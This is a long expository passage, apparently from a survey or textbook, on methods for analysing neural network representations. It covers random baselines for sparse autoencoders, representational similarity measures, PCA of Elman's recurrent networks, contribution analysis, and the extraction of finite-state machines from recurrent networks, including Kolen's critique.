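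Another kind of test keeps the language model trained and makes the autoencoder partly random. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) took the directions that an autoencoder uses to rebuild activations and either fixed them at random values or let them move only a limited distance from random starting values. The version with limited movement scored 0.88 for interpretability, against 0.90 for an ordinary autoencoder, and did at least as well when the researchers used it to edit facts in the model's output. But the directions only had to keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with their starting values, which leaves room for a good deal of learning. When the directions were completely fixed, the editing score fell from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62, which is still high for random directions.

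Some tests do separate the random versions from the trained ones. One uses a language model's circuit for working out who received something, as in "John gave a drink to Mary". *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports that autoencoders with fixed random directions were markedly worse than trained ones at controlling this circuit through a few features. It also reports that a random transformer scored higher than a trained one on a common measure of whether removing features affects only the intended concept.

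A random baseline can also narrow a claim without refuting it. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model on examples changes its activations in a detectable way. The change was also detectable using a random set of directions, so the paper does not call it a signature in the autoencoder's features. Detecting the change this way also takes less compute, because it doesn't require a trained autoencoder. Only one random set was tested, and the paper limits its conclusion accordingly.

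### Comparing two networks by their distances

Sejnowski and Rosenberg judged by eye that their three trees were alike. In *How Can I Know What You Think?*, Laakso and Cottrell (1998) credit them with the first use of cluster analysis on a network's representations, but object that the method gives no number for how similar two networks are. They proposed skipping the tree and comparing the distances directly, an approach they developed further in a 2000 journal article.

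Laakso and Cottrell were answering a philosophical argument. Paul Churchland had proposed that concepts get their content from their positions in a network's state space. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore replied that two people's concepts could then be compared only if their spaces had the same dimensions, and that nobody could tell whether they did without already knowing what the dimensions meant. Laakso and Cottrell argued that the dimensions needn't match, because two networks represent things in the same way if the things stand at the same relative distances in both.

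To measure this, an analyst gives both networks the same m inputs and lists the m(m − 1)/2 distances between pairs of hidden patterns in each. The correlation between the two lists is the measure of similarity. The four words above have six distances, which in a fixed order are:

0.10, 0.86, 0.99, 0.78, 0.92, 0.20

Suppose a second network, with three hidden units, gives "cat" the pattern (0.2, 0.9, 0.5), "dog" (0.2, 0.7, 0.5), "chase" (0.8, 0.3, 0.5) and "sleep" (0.8, 0.3, 0.8). Its distances, in the same order, are:

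0.20, 0.85, 0.90, 0.72, 0.78, 0.30

The correlation is 0.99, although the networks have different numbers of units and no unit in one corresponds to a unit in the other. Shifting, rotating, reflecting or uniformly enlarging either set of points would not change the correlation.

Laakso and Cottrell tested the method on networks that sorted 627 measurements of coloured samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They coded the measurements in four ways, which they compared to species with different sense organs. Networks trained on the same code had correlations above 0.87. Networks with different codes were also similar, with correlations above 0.8 for three of the codes.

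That second result is weaker than it sounds, because the three codes were themselves correlated, two of them almost perfectly. The fourth code numbered the samples in order and was almost uncorrelated with the others. Networks trained on it were less similar to the rest, and in a second experiment, with less training, their correlation with one of the other types was only about 0.3. The evidence is better for networks of different sizes. Networks with three to ten hidden units, trained on the same code, had an average correlation of 0.93 with each other. The correlation between their hidden distances and the input distances was only 0.23 or 0.33, depending on the code. Since random layers tend to preserve the distances in their inputs, the low correlations with the input suggest that training had reorganised the colours.

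Even so, a high correlation may require little more than agreement on the categories. If two networks place each color in its own tight cluster, distances in both will mostly be small within colors and large between them. The networks could arrange the shades within each cluster quite differently without changing the correlation much.

### From hidden units to brains

Neuroscientists have a similar problem when they compare a model with a brain, because they don't know which unit should correspond to which neuron or point in a brain scan. *Representational Similarity Analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) addressed this with a table called a representational dissimilarity matrix, which records how much the response patterns differ for each pair of stimuli (MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit, Cambridge). The matrix has a row and a column for each stimulus, so researchers can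 compare a matrix from a brain scan with one from a network.

This is close to Laakso and Cottrell's procedure, though researchers often measure the difference between two patterns as 1 minus their correlation rather than as a distance. The method comes mainly from mathematical psychology, which had long studied how people judge similarity, but its proponents have also acknowledged Laakso and Cottrell's work.

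Machine-learning researchers commonly use a related method called linear centered kernel alignment, or CKA. It subtracts each unit's average activation, then takes every pair of inputs, multiplies their patterns unit by unit, and adds up the products. This gives a table of similarities for each network, and CKA is the cosine between the two tables. For the two small networks above, it is also about 0.99. Other methods measure how well a weighted sum of one network's activations can predict those of another. These can give different results from methods that compare distances. For example, multiplying one unit's activations by ten changes most of the distances but doesn't affect the prediction, because the weights can compensate.

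A more serious fault is that different mechanisms can produce the same distances. Suppose one network responds only to colour and another only to shape, and the stimuli are red apples and yellow bananas. Both networks will separate the apples from the bananas, and their matrices may match perfectly. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that mistakenly inferring similar mechanisms from similar geometry could explain contradictory findings about whether artificial networks represent images as the primate visual system does. Adding green apples and red balls to the stimuli would expose the difference between the two networks. It is much harder to know which confounds remain in photographs of natural scenes, which vary in thousands of ways at once.

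Brown and Farivar argue in *The topology of representational geometry* that pairwise distances can also miss the overall shape of a set of patterns, such as whether they form a ring. They compare such shapes using tools from topology, the study of properties unchanged by stretching and bending. In *The topology and geometry of neural representations*, Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024) also use topology to extend representational similarity analysis, hoping to ignore noise and differences between individual brains that don't affect the computation.

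Cluster trees compare snapshots of a network's activity but lose the order in which the snapshots occurred. Elman pointed out this limitation in 1990, and it applies equally to ordinary distance matrices. For a network that processes a sentence word by word, the path from one state to the next may matter more than the distances between states, and Elman was already beginning to use principal component analysis to plot that path.

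## Principal component analysis of recurrent networks

A plot of a path through state space can show only two or three axes, but the space has dozens or hundreds of dimensions. Individual hidden units rarely work as axes, because a difference such as singular versus plural may be spread over many units. Principal component analysis (PCA) calculates new axes from the activations. The first is the direction in which the activations vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variation perpendicular to all earlier axes.

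### Covariance and eigenvectors

The analyst runs many inputs through the trained network, saves the hidden activations h each time, and subtracts their average, m. The covariance matrix S summarises how the units vary together:

S = average of (h − m)(h − m)ᵀ

Each diagonal entry is the variance of one unit. The other entries are positive if two units tend to rise together, negative if one tends to rise when the other falls, and zero if they are uncorrelated. The principal components are the eigenvectors of S, the directions v that satisfy

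S v = λ v

The eigenvalue λ is the variance of the activations along v. A network with 70 hidden units has 70 components, and their eigenvalues add up to the total variance of the units. Dividing an eigenvalue by this total gives that component's share of the variance.

Suppose a network has two uncorrelated hidden units whose activations are not limited to the range 0 to 1. The first unit's activation depends on the input word and has a variance of 9. The second unit's activation is −0.5 after a singular noun and 0.5 after a plural one, so its variance is 0.25 if the two kinds of noun are equally common. The covariance matrix S has 9 and 0.25 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so each principal component corresponds to one unit. The first component accounts for 9/9.25, or 97%, of the variance but carries no information about grammatical number.

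Suppose an output unit that determines the choice between "sees" and "see" has a weight of 0.1 from the word unit and 10 from the number unit. A typical change of 3 in the word unit changes the output unit's total input by only 0.3, while going from singular to plural changes it by 10. The choice of verb depends almost entirely on the component with 3% of the variance, so an analyst who plotted only the first component would miss it.

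### NETtalk's vowels

Rosenberg used principal components before Elman did. In *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations* (1987), he applied factor analysis to a new version of NETtalk, extracting principal components and then rotating them to make them easier to interpret. This version had a separate output unit for each phoneme, so the output code no longer described how a speaker produces the sounds. Clustering still separated nearly all the vowels from the consonants, so the earlier code can't have been the only reason for that split.

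Rosenberg averaged the activations of the 80 hidden units for each phoneme over 1,000 words not used in training. He then analysed the correlations among ten vowels. Three factors explained 68% of the variance, and he interpreted them as lowness, backness and frontness of the tongue. A weighted sum of the three matched standard values for tongue height with a correlation of 0.96, and another matched tongue position equally well. The factors therefore explained about 92% of the variance in each measure, while three random factors would explain about a third on average.

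The network had received no information about tongues. Rosenberg traced the pattern to English spelling, because the letters that commonly spell a vowel are a good guide to the tongue's position and a weaker guide to its height. The components described a real regularity in the hidden layer, but that regularity was largely present in the relation between inputs and outputs.

### A grammar with relative clauses

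The word classes in Elman's 1990 network, such as noun, were fixed properties of words, but whether a noun is a subject or an object depends on the sentence. Critics such as Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn questioned whether connectionist networks could represent this kind of structure. *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure* (Elman, 1991) took up the question with a simple recurrent network and a harder artificial language.

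The language had eight common nouns (four singular and four plural), the names John and Mary, six verbs in singular and plural forms, the word "who" and a full stop. "Chase" and "feed" required an object, "see" and "hear" could take one, and "walk" and "live" took none. Any noun except a name could take a relative clause, and nouns inside that clause could take their own, as in "boys who girls who dogs chase see hear". As in 1990, each item had its own input unit, so the singular and plural of the same noun had separate units.

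Relative clauses make it harder to predict the next word. In "dog who boys feed sees girl", the verb "sees" must agree with "dog", although "boys" is nearer. "Feed" needs an object, but none follows it because "dog" already fills that role.

Elman's network had 26 input units, three hidden layers of 10, 70 and 10 units, and 26 output units. The main hidden layer, with 70 units, was also connected to 70 context units. The 10-unit layers compressed the word codes on the way in and out.

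Training had four phases, each with five passes through 10,000 sentences. The first phase used only simple sentences. The share of sentences with relative clauses then rose to 25%, 50% and finally 75%. In the last phase, sentences averaged about six words, and the longest had 16. In earlier pilot work, networks that received the full range of sentences from the start failed to learn the task.

Elman tested the trained network on new sentences, comparing its outputs with word frequencies as in 1990. The error was 0.177, down from 12.45 before training. The lowest possible error with all outputs equally active was 1.92. The average cosine between the outputs and the frequencies was 0.852. After "boys who Mary chases", the network predicted a verb that agreed with "boys" and did not predict an object for "chases". It had therefore retained some information about the first noun through the relative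 clause.

### Sentences as paths

To find that record, Elman ran the training set through the frozen network and calculated the 70 principal components of the main hidden layer's activations. He then traced sentences with nearly the same words along individual components, so that differences between their paths would mostly reflect grammar.

The second component marked the number of the main subject. The paths of "boy hears boys" and "boys hear boys" separated at the first word and came together at the verb. The paths of "boy who boys chase chases boy" and "boys who boys chase chase boy" also separated at the first word but stayed apart through the relative clause and came together only at the main verb. The network had not been trained on either of the longer sentences.

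The timing is good evidence that this component tracks agreement. A memory that simply faded would lose the first noun after a similar number of words in both pairs. Instead, the difference disappeared at the second word in one pair and the fifth in the other, exactly when the grammar stopped requiring it. The paths also met even though the verbs at that point, such as "hears" and "hear", were different inputs.

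Elman plotted the first and third components to show differences between verb types. "Walks", "sees" and "chases" fell at different places in this plane, depending on whether they excluded, allowed or required an object. The same plot separated subject nouns from object nouns, so the two instances of "boy" in "boy chases boy" occupied different positions. The fourth component, which he mentions but doesn't plot, separated nouns from verbs whatever their role.

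Depth of embedding was visible in the plane of the first and eleventh components. "Boy chases boy" traced a path from the subject at the lower left, up to the verb, and across to the object. In "boy chases boy who chases boy", the relative clause repeated roughly the same path, shifted left and slightly down. A relative clause inside that one shifted the path again. The position of the clause also depended on whether it described the subject or the object. Elman reports that the pattern held for all sentences with the same grammatical form.

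Elman concluded that the network represented constituent structure, the grouping of words into phrases and clauses that nest inside larger ones, without the separate symbols and memory used in conventional theories. A parser in those theories typically puts each unfinished clause on a stack and returns to it later. Elman's network instead represented clauses through systematic shifts in its whole state, with no separate place for each one. He compared words to the numbers of a combination lock, which change the lock's state but are not stored in it.

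The displacement worked for about three levels of embedding, after which the representation degraded. This hurt predictions most when an unfinished main clause still needed its verb. Elman found gradual limits like this appealing because people also struggle with deeply nested sentences and do better when the meaning helps. But his grammar ignored meaning, so the experiment could not test whether meaning would also help the network.

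### Choosing what to plot

PCA determines the components, but the analyst chooses which ones to show. Seventy components can be paired in 2,415 ways, and some pairs may look orderly by chance. Elman found the component for number by examining paths along various dimensions, but he does not explain how he chose the eleventh for depth. He plots the eigenvalues of all 70 components but does not report how much of the variance the selected ones explain. A component that explains little variance can still be important, as the two-unit example shows, so the larger concern is that searching many components can turn up patterns by chance. An analyst could reduce this risk by choosing the components on some sentences and testing them on others, and by reporting how often a random direction separates the same sentences equally well. Elman partly addresses the concern by reporting consistency across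 sentences of the same form.

He also acknowledged that PCA is linear, while the next layer can combine the components nonlinearly, so the plots might give an incomplete picture of the computation. The abstract nevertheless states that the network "solves the task by developing" these representations. The good predictions show that information about the first noun reached the output through the hidden layer, but not that the network read it from the second component rather than from a small difference spread over the other components.

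Bullinaria, in *Analyzing the Internal Representations of Trained Neural Networks*, trained another reading network, a modified NETtalk with 300 hidden units, until it pronounced all 2,998 words in its training set correctly. The first two components separated the average patterns for vowels, consonants and silent letters. At the level of individual words, however, exceptions such as "give" fell among words with the other pronunciation of "i", although the network pronounced them correctly. The first three components held only 9.6%, 7.8% and 6.7% of the variance, so a plot of them omits about three quarters of it. In a version with 30 hidden units, the first three still held only 38%.

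Bullinaria also identified a more basic limitation of PCA, which is that it treats all hidden units alike, however strongly they connect to the output. He tried discriminant analysis, which uses labels to find the direction that best separates chosen groups, such as words with a long and a short "i". With 160 words, it separated the groups perfectly, but it did the same when he assigned the words to groups at random, because some direction almost always fits when there are fewer points than dimensions. With all 511 relevant words, 98% of the variance along the best direction lay between the real groups, against 61% for random ones. Even then, the direction failed to classify new words that the network pronounced correctly. Results from discriminant analysis therefore still need to be checked against random groupings and new data.

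### Contribution analysis

Sanger's contribution analysis, from 1989, takes the output weights into account. As Shultz and Elman, in *Analyzing Cross Connected Networks*, describe it, the contribution of a hidden unit to an output unit for a given input is

contribution = output weight × hidden activation × sign of the target

The sign is positive if the output should be on and negative if it should be off. A positive contribution therefore pushes the output towards the right answer, and a negative one pushes it away.

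Sanger calculated these products for a small version of NETtalk, which gave a three-dimensional array with one entry for each combination of output unit, hidden unit and input. He then applied PCA to slices of the array. A slice for one output unit shows which hidden units work together to produce its output, while a slice for one hidden unit shows which outputs it contributes to.

In the two-unit example, multiplying by the weights reverses the result of ordinary PCA. Leaving out the sign, the word unit's contribution has a variance of 0.1² × 9 = 0.09, and the number unit's contribution has a variance of 10² × 0.25 = 25. The first component now corresponds to number and accounts for 99.6% of the variance.

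Shultz and Elman adapted principal component analysis to networks in which the inputs and every hidden layer connect directly to the output. In such networks, the activations of any one hidden layer show only part of what determines the output. One task was to add or multiply two numbers and compare the result with a third. In all three networks that learned only addition, the first component separated "greater than" from "less than", with "equal to" in between, and the second separated equal from unequal. In networks that learned both operations, the components also separated addition from multiplication.

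Some of the separation in that last result may have come directly from an input unit rather than from the hidden units. This unit was 0 for addition and 1 for multiplication, and the contributions analysed included its direct connection to the output.

The sign of the target caused a different problem. In another task, the network had to tell apart two interlocking spirals, where each point on one spiral has a mirror image through the centre on the other. The plots placed these pairs together because inputs of 0.4 and −0.4 make opposite contributions through the same weight, and multiplying them by opposite targets makes them equal. Shultz and Elman recognised that the sign obscured how the network told the spirals apart, and noted that a network has no access to the target when it produces its answer. In *Analysis of unscaled contributions in cross connected networks*, Shultz and Oshima-Takane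 (1994) redefined a contribution as just the weight times the activation.

Another problem was that Shultz and Elman applied PCA to correlations rather than covariances. Computing correlations divides each contribution by its standard deviation, which cancels the size of the weight included in it. In the two-unit example, both contributions would have a variance of 1, and number would no longer stand out. *Analysis of Unstandardized Contributions in Cross Connected Networks* (Shultz, Oshima-Takane and Takane, 1994) reported that covariances gave more valid results because they accounted for the weights.

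Researchers make a similar calculation for transformers. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, and the model uses the final total to score every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Apart from a rescaling step, each score is the sum of the components' contributions, so a researcher can calculate how much each component raised or lowered it. Barez and colleagues include this effect in their definition of induction heads, which are attention heads that help a model continue a repeated sequence. After "A B C … A B", an induction head must attend to the earlier C and increase the score for C as the next token.

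Sanger's method and present-day attribution differ mainly in what they do after the multiplication. Sanger used PCA to find groups of contributions that varied together across many inputs, while present-day attribution often explains one output at a time. Some newer methods also trace contributions back through several layers, from one learned feature to another, and draw the result as a graph.

A component can make a large contribution to an output even if removing it would barely change that output. Suppose two hidden units contribute 6 and 5 to the input of a logistic output unit. With both present, the output unit's activation is almost exactly 1. Removing only the second lowers it to 0.998, and removing only the first lowers it to 0.993.

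### A curve from random steps

Orderly plots can also come from data with no learned structure. Take a network that counts from 0 to 4 with four units, turning on one more unit at each count: 0000, 1000, 1100, 1110, 1111. Its first two components hold 65% and 18% of the variance, and the five states have these coordinates:

| Count | Component 1 | Component 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.97 | 0.44 |
| 1 | −0.60 | −0.17 |
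| 2 | 0 | −0.54 |
| 3 | 0.60 | −0.17 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.44 |

The points form a neat U, with the counts in order along it. The path itself bends, because each step changes a different unit and is therefore at a right angle to all the others.

PCA produces nearly the same U if the counter is replaced with a state that drifts at random, taking four steps of length 1 in a space with thousands of dimensions. Random directions in such a space are almost at right angles to each other, so the distances between the five states are nearly the same as the counter's. With more steps, the later components become waves with more and more turns, and a researcher might be tempted to interpret each one.

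Plots of how a language model represents a count or a position in a text should show a smooth curve whenever neighbouring counts have similar activations and distant counts have different ones. Random drift is enough to produce this pattern, so other evidence is needed to show that the model counts. Elman's paths are less open to this problem because they jump between distant regions from word to word. He also compared sentences that differed in only a few words, and random drift would not bring two of their paths together at the main verb.

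### Changing the activations

The best way to answer most of these objections is to change the activations along a component and observe the output. In the two-unit example, adding 1 to the number unit after a singular noun makes the network output the plural verb, while adding 3 to the word unit has almost no effect. The intervention shows that the number unit is the important direction even though its variance is small.

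The same test could be applied to Elman's network. A researcher could stop it after "boy who boys chase", move the hidden state along the second component to where it would be after "boys who boys chase", and leave everything else unchanged. If the predicted verb changed from singular to plural, the network would be using the information about grammatical number in that component. If the prediction stayed the same, the information it used would have to be elsewhere. For a model that seems to represent a count as a curve, a researcher would move the state from one point on the curve to another and check whether the model behaves as if the count had changed.

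Interventions need their own controls. Shifting a network's state far enough in almost any direction will disturb it, so the researcher should compare the result with random shifts of the same size. The new state should also resemble states that occur in normal use. Removing a component can hide its role, because a network that stores grammatical number in two places may work just as well after losing one of them.

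Distributed alignment search uses causal effects to choose the axes. The researcher proposes variables that might explain the behaviour, such as whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. The method then learns a rotation of the activations that aligns some of the new axes with those variables. PCA also rotates the activations, but it chooses the axes by variance alone.

### PCA on language models

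PCA remains attractive for language models because it is fast and stable, and because no other method can rebuild the activations with less squared error from the same number of directions. Barez and colleagues recommend it mainly for small-scale work and as a baseline for newer methods. In a 2025 benchmark they report, PCA did worse than most of the methods compared, including sparse autoencoders, at detecting whether a text involves a given concept and at steering, which means pushing the activations along a direction to change what the model writes.

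Variance over all text may be a poor guide to which directions matter, because much of the interesting information depends on context. A direction that matters only inside computer code, for example, may contribute little to the variance of a general sample. PCA also forces its directions to be at right angles, while a model's features may overlap. If two independent features vary equally and point 45 degrees apart, the first component lies halfway between them and holds 85% of the variance, and both components mix the two features. Sparse autoencoders avoid this constraint because they can learn more directions than there are units, at any angle to each other.

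PCA does better on some other tasks. In a second 2025 benchmark, it sometimes beat sparse autoencoders at localisation, which means finding where in the activations a model holds a particular piece of information. Simple methods that use labelled examples still generally beat PCA, but to use them the researcher must know in advance which concept to look for.

Researchers have also revisited other ways of reducing or decomposing activations. Independent component analysis looks for statistically independent signals, whereas PCA guarantees only that its components are uncorrelated. Early work found it no easier to interpret than sparse autoencoders, but a 2026 study cited by Barez and colleagues found comparable performance. The study attributed the earlier results partly to implementations poorly suited to neural network activations. Semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation, which builds each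 activation by adding features and never subtracting them, has also matched sparse autoencoders in small evaluations, though nobody has compared them systematically at large scale.

Bullinaria applied multidimensional scaling, which arranges points in a few dimensions to preserve the distances between them, to the average patterns in his reading network. In two dimensions, the rank order of the distances had a correlation of 0.82 with the original order, compared with 0.56 for the first two principal components. A supervised version from 2026 projects a language model's activations so that the distances reflect similarities between labelled concepts. Because the labels help determine the picture, this version needs to be checked on random groupings, as Bullinaria did with discriminant analysis.

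## Extracting finite-state machines from recurrent networks

A principal component plot shows the paths that a few sentences take through state space. A finite-state machine, or automaton, describes the response to every possible input with a limited number of states and rules for moving between them. If a recurrent network behaves like such a machine, a small diagram can describe its behavior in place of the weights.

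A finite-state machine can decide whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. It needs two states, Even and Odd, and starts in Even. A 1 switches it to the other state, and a 0 leaves it where it is. It accepts the string if it ends in Odd and rejects it otherwise. Given 1101, it moves to Odd, returns to Even, stays there for the 0, then moves to Odd and accepts.

A deterministic finite-state machine consists of an alphabet, a finite set of states, a start state, a set of accepting states and a function δ that gives the next state for each state and symbol, such as δ(Even, 1) = Odd. Regular languages are the sets of strings that such machines can recognise.

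### Graded state machines

In *Graded State Machines* (1991), Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland trained a simple recurrent network on a grammar that the psychologist Arthur Reber had used in experiments on people. The grammar is a diagram of nodes joined by arrows, each labeled with one of five letters. Any route from the start to the end spells a grammatical string, such as TXS or PTVV. Every letter appears on two arrows, so knowing the current letter is not enough to identify the current node.

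The network had three hidden units and learned to predict the next letter by training on 60,000 random grammatical strings. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues counted a string as accepted if the network gave each successive letter an activation above 0.3. The network accepted all 20,000 grammatical strings in one test and, in another, only the 260 grammatical strings among 130,000 random ones.

After the first X in the string TXX, the three hidden units had activations of 0.74, 0.00 and 0.93, and the network predicted S or X. After the second X, the activations were 0.06, 0.09 and 0.99, and it predicted T or V. A cluster tree grouped such activation patterns by grammar node, regardless of the current letter. The network used each pattern as context for the next letter, so it moved between groups of patterns much as the finite-state machine moves between nodes.

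This match depended on the shortage of hidden units. A network with 15 also learned the grammar, but only two of the grammar's nodes had a single cluster each. The others had separate clusters for the different arrows leading to them, although knowing the arrow did not help predict the next letter. Having only three units could also cause errors. Two of the nodes allow the same next letters but lead to different nodes, and some three-unit networks gave them nearly the same pattern and could not tell the first X from the second.

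Traces of the path are useful when the task depends on them. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues trained another 15-unit network on 21 strings of at most eight letters. Because of this limit, the possible endings depended on how many letters had already appeared. After TSSXXV, the network predicted P or V. After TSSSXXV, it predicted only V, because the ending PS would have made the string too long. On the 22 other grammatical strings of these lengths, it made 165 predictions, of which 10 included a wrong letter and 10 omitted a possible one.

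The three researchers called such networks graded state machines. Two states of an ordinary machine are either the same or different, but two hidden patterns can be similar enough to give the same prediction and still differ slightly in a way that records earlier letters. A cluster tree shows these differences, but the analyst has to decide which of them mark separate states.

### Cells, transitions and merging

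Giles, Miller and colleagues (1992) automated that decision and extracted complete machines in *Learning and Extracting Finite State Automata with Second-Order Recurrent Neural Networks*. Watrous and Kuhn (1991) demonstrated another extraction method at about the same time in *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks*. Omlin and Giles (1996) give the fullest account of Giles's procedure in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*.

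Their networks read a string of 0s and 1s and classify it at the end, accepting it if a designated response unit is above 0.5. In these second-order networks, each weight multiplies the product of a hidden unit and an input unit:

Sᵢ(t+1) = g(Σ Wᵢⱼₖ Sⱼ(t) Iₖ(t))

Here S is the list of hidden activations, I is the input, g is the logistic function, and the sum runs over all j and k. Only one input unit is on at a time, so each symbol in effect has its own table of weights that turns the current state into the next, much like the function δ. Extraction doesn't require this design. Manolios and Fanelli also observed ordinary recurrent networks emulating finite-state machines in *First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata*.

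The procedure first divides the range of each hidden unit into q equal intervals. With N units, this cuts the state space into q^N cells. Three units give 8 cells with q = 2, one for each combination of low and high activations, and 27 with q = 3. The eight-unit networks that Omlin and Giles studied have 256 cells with q = 2 and 100 million with q = 10.

The procedure visits only the cells that the network reaches. It starts from the network's initial state, tries each symbol and records which cell the network enters. If the cell is new, it becomes a state of the machine, and the procedure tries each symbol from there as well. Otherwise, the procedure records only the transition. It stops when every state has a transition for every symbol.

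Suppose a network with three hidden units has learned to detect an odd number of 1s, and its first hidden unit is the response unit. With q = 2, and with L and H for low and high activations, the procedure might record these transitions:

| Cell | Answer | After a 0 | After a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLL (start) | reject | LLH | HHL |
| LLH | reject | LLH | HHL |
| HHL | accept | HHL | LLH |

The network reaches only three of the eight cells. The last step is to merge equivalent states, from which every possible continuation gets the same answer. A standard algorithm does this and always produces the smallest machine with the same behaviour. LLL and LLH both reject, and each symbol leads from both to the same cell, so they merge into Even. HHL becomes Odd. The network's states also distinguished whether it had read any input, but merging removed this distinction because it never affects the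 answer.

The riskiest step comes earlier, when the procedure records a cell's transitions by following only the first hidden state that reaches it. A cell contains many possible hidden states, and a recorded transition is correct for the whole cell only if all of them would lead to the same next cell on the same input.

### Accuracy on random grammars

*Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks* reports a test of the procedure on a grammar that the researchers had not seen. A program generated a random machine with ten states and labelled 1,000 strings for training. The researchers trained two networks with six hidden units and two with ten, and three of the four learned all the labels. They extracted the same ten-state machine from one of the ten-unit networks with q = 2 and from a six-unit network with q = 2, 3 or 4. They chose this machine as their guess,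 then looked up the grammar and found that they were right. The networks themselves usually misclassified fewer than 1% of the strings of up to 15 symbols.

Omlin and Giles then measured accuracy more systematically, again with a random ten-state machine. They trained 25 networks on each of five training sets and extracted machines with every q from 2 to 10. They discarded the machines that misclassified any training string, then chose the one with the smallest q, which always had the fewest states too. These are the average error rates of the networks and the chosen machines:

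| Training strings | Network, up to 15 symbols | Machine, up to 15 symbols | Network, 1,000 symbols | Machine, 1,000 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.84% | 0.01% | 4.59% | 0.02% |
| 700 | 1.63% | 0.10% | 7.68% | 0.92% |
| 300 | 9.74% | 3.21% | 25.89% | 12.39% |
| 100 | 38.09% | 38.19% | 47.47% | 37.38% |
| 50 | 57.96% | 39.53% | 60.24% | 41.70% |

With enough training data, the extracted machines are much more accurate than the networks, especially on long strings. A network's hidden state can drift a little at each step until the network gives the wrong answer. An extracted machine cannot drift because it is always in exactly one state.

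But a machine that outperforms its network does not describe it accurately. With 1,000 training strings, the network misclassified 4.59% of the longest strings and the machine 0.02%, so the two must have disagreed on about one in 22 of those strings. Omlin and Giles compared each of them with the grammar but not with each other. Their rule for choosing a machine also favours small ones, which helps when the true grammar has only ten states but could mislead a researcher who wants to know whether a network has learned something more complicated.

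### Kolen's objection

Kolen argued in *Fool's Gold* that these methods can produce a finite-state machine from a network that isn't one. In automata theory, two states are equivalent only if they give the same outputs for all possible future inputs. The cells group hidden states by their position, which may be a poor guide to their future outputs.

One of Kolen's examples repeatedly doubles a number and drops the whole part, so that 0.60 becomes 1.20 and then 0.20. The observer sees only whether the number is in the lower, middle or upper third of the range from 0 to 1. Starting from 0.30 and 0.31, the sequences are:

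0.30, 0.60, 0.20, 0.40, 0.80, 0.60

0.31, 0.62, 0.24, 0.48, 0.96, 0.92

The observer can't tell the two states apart for the first five readings, but at the sixth, one is in the middle third and the other is in the upper third. Smaller cells only delay the split, because each step doubles the gap between the states. Kolen also built a network with three recurrent units that behaves this way. He started it from 1,000 points within 0.01 of a common centre, and after seven steps their outputs were no longer all the same. The extraction procedure would miss such a split if it followed only the first state to enter a cell.

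His other argument concerns the observer's choice of cells. In his example, an observer regularly notes whether a dot on a turning wheel is to the right or left of a line. The record alternates between runs of r's and runs of l's of nearly equal length. No finite-state machine can describe the language produced by a collection of wheels with different speeds, because the runs can be arbitrarily long and their lengths must match. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead of two, the language belongs to a still more complex class, although the wheels are the same. Kolen concluded that the complexity comes from the method of observation.

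The wheel is a weaker analogy for networks that classify strings, because their response unit determines which hidden states accept and the observer can't choose that boundary freely. The unlimited run lengths also come from pooling many wheels, since each wheel alone produces at most three kinds of sentence. But the more general worry is justified, because Omlin and Giles themselves extracted three different machines from one network, with q = 3, 6 and 8, and all three classified the training strings correctly.

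Kolen accepted that the objection doesn't matter to an engineer who wants a finite-state machine and will throw the network away. Much of Giles's work had this kind of goal, since it aimed to recover a grammar. But the objection is serious for anyone who wants to explain the network.

### Testing whether a network is finite-state

Casey (1996) gave a theoretical reply in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation*, proving that a recurrent network performing a finite-state computation must organise its state space to mimic the states of the smallest machine for that computation. According to Blair and Pollack (1995), in *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, this means that Giles's procedure will recover the machine if the cells are small enough and the network implements it robustly. Casey also claimed that networks with noisy hidden states can perform only finite-state computations, and he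 published a corrected proof in *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages* (1998). Noise weakens Kolen's example, since a network can't reliably use differences smaller than the noise. But researchers can't determine from Casey's theorem about state space whether a particular network is finite-state.

Blair and Pollack developed a test for whether a trained network behaves like a finite-state machine. They begin with two regions of state space, one accepting and one rejecting. Whenever the same symbol sends states in one region to different regions, they split that region, and they repeat this until no more splits are needed. If the splitting stops, the resulting machine matches the network exactly. In practice, they approximate state space with a grid of points and repeat the analysis on finer grids. The network is probably finite-state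 if the machine stays the same size, and probably not if it keeps growing.

They applied the test to seven networks with two hidden units, each trained on a small set of strings. One network had learned all its training examples after 371 passes, but the analysis produced a machine with as many as 2,564 states. The next pass moved the weights by a total distance of only 0.004, and the analysis then produced a machine with four states. Three other networks were still not finite-state after 10,000 passes. For one of them, the machine grew from 341 states on a 200 × 200 grid to 881 on a 500 × 500 grid, although a three-state machine could classify the same training examples.

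Kolen's concern therefore applied to only some of these networks, and their success on the training examples didn't show which. Some recurrent networks also learn to count, which a finite-state machine can do only up to a fixed limit. Blair and Pollack's test can expose such cases, but it's practical only for very small networks. At the finer resolution, a network with two hidden units requires 250,000 grid points, while one with eight would require about 4 × 10²¹.

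Das and Mozer instead changed the network, designing one that groups its hidden states during training. They assumed that the task needs a finite set of states and that errors in the weights merely blur them. This design makes extraction easier, but it presupposes that the network is a finite-state machine, so it can't be used to answer Kolen's question about ordinary networks. Omlin and Giles also objected that some tasks might be harder for such networks to learn.

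In *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, Jacobsson, Frank and Federici applied an algorithm called CrySSMEx to an ordinary network that predicted language. CrySSMEx extracts finite-state descriptions without examining the network's weights or connections. Their version extracts Moore machines, which attach an output to each state, so it can describe networks that do more than accept or reject inputs.

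### Asking the network

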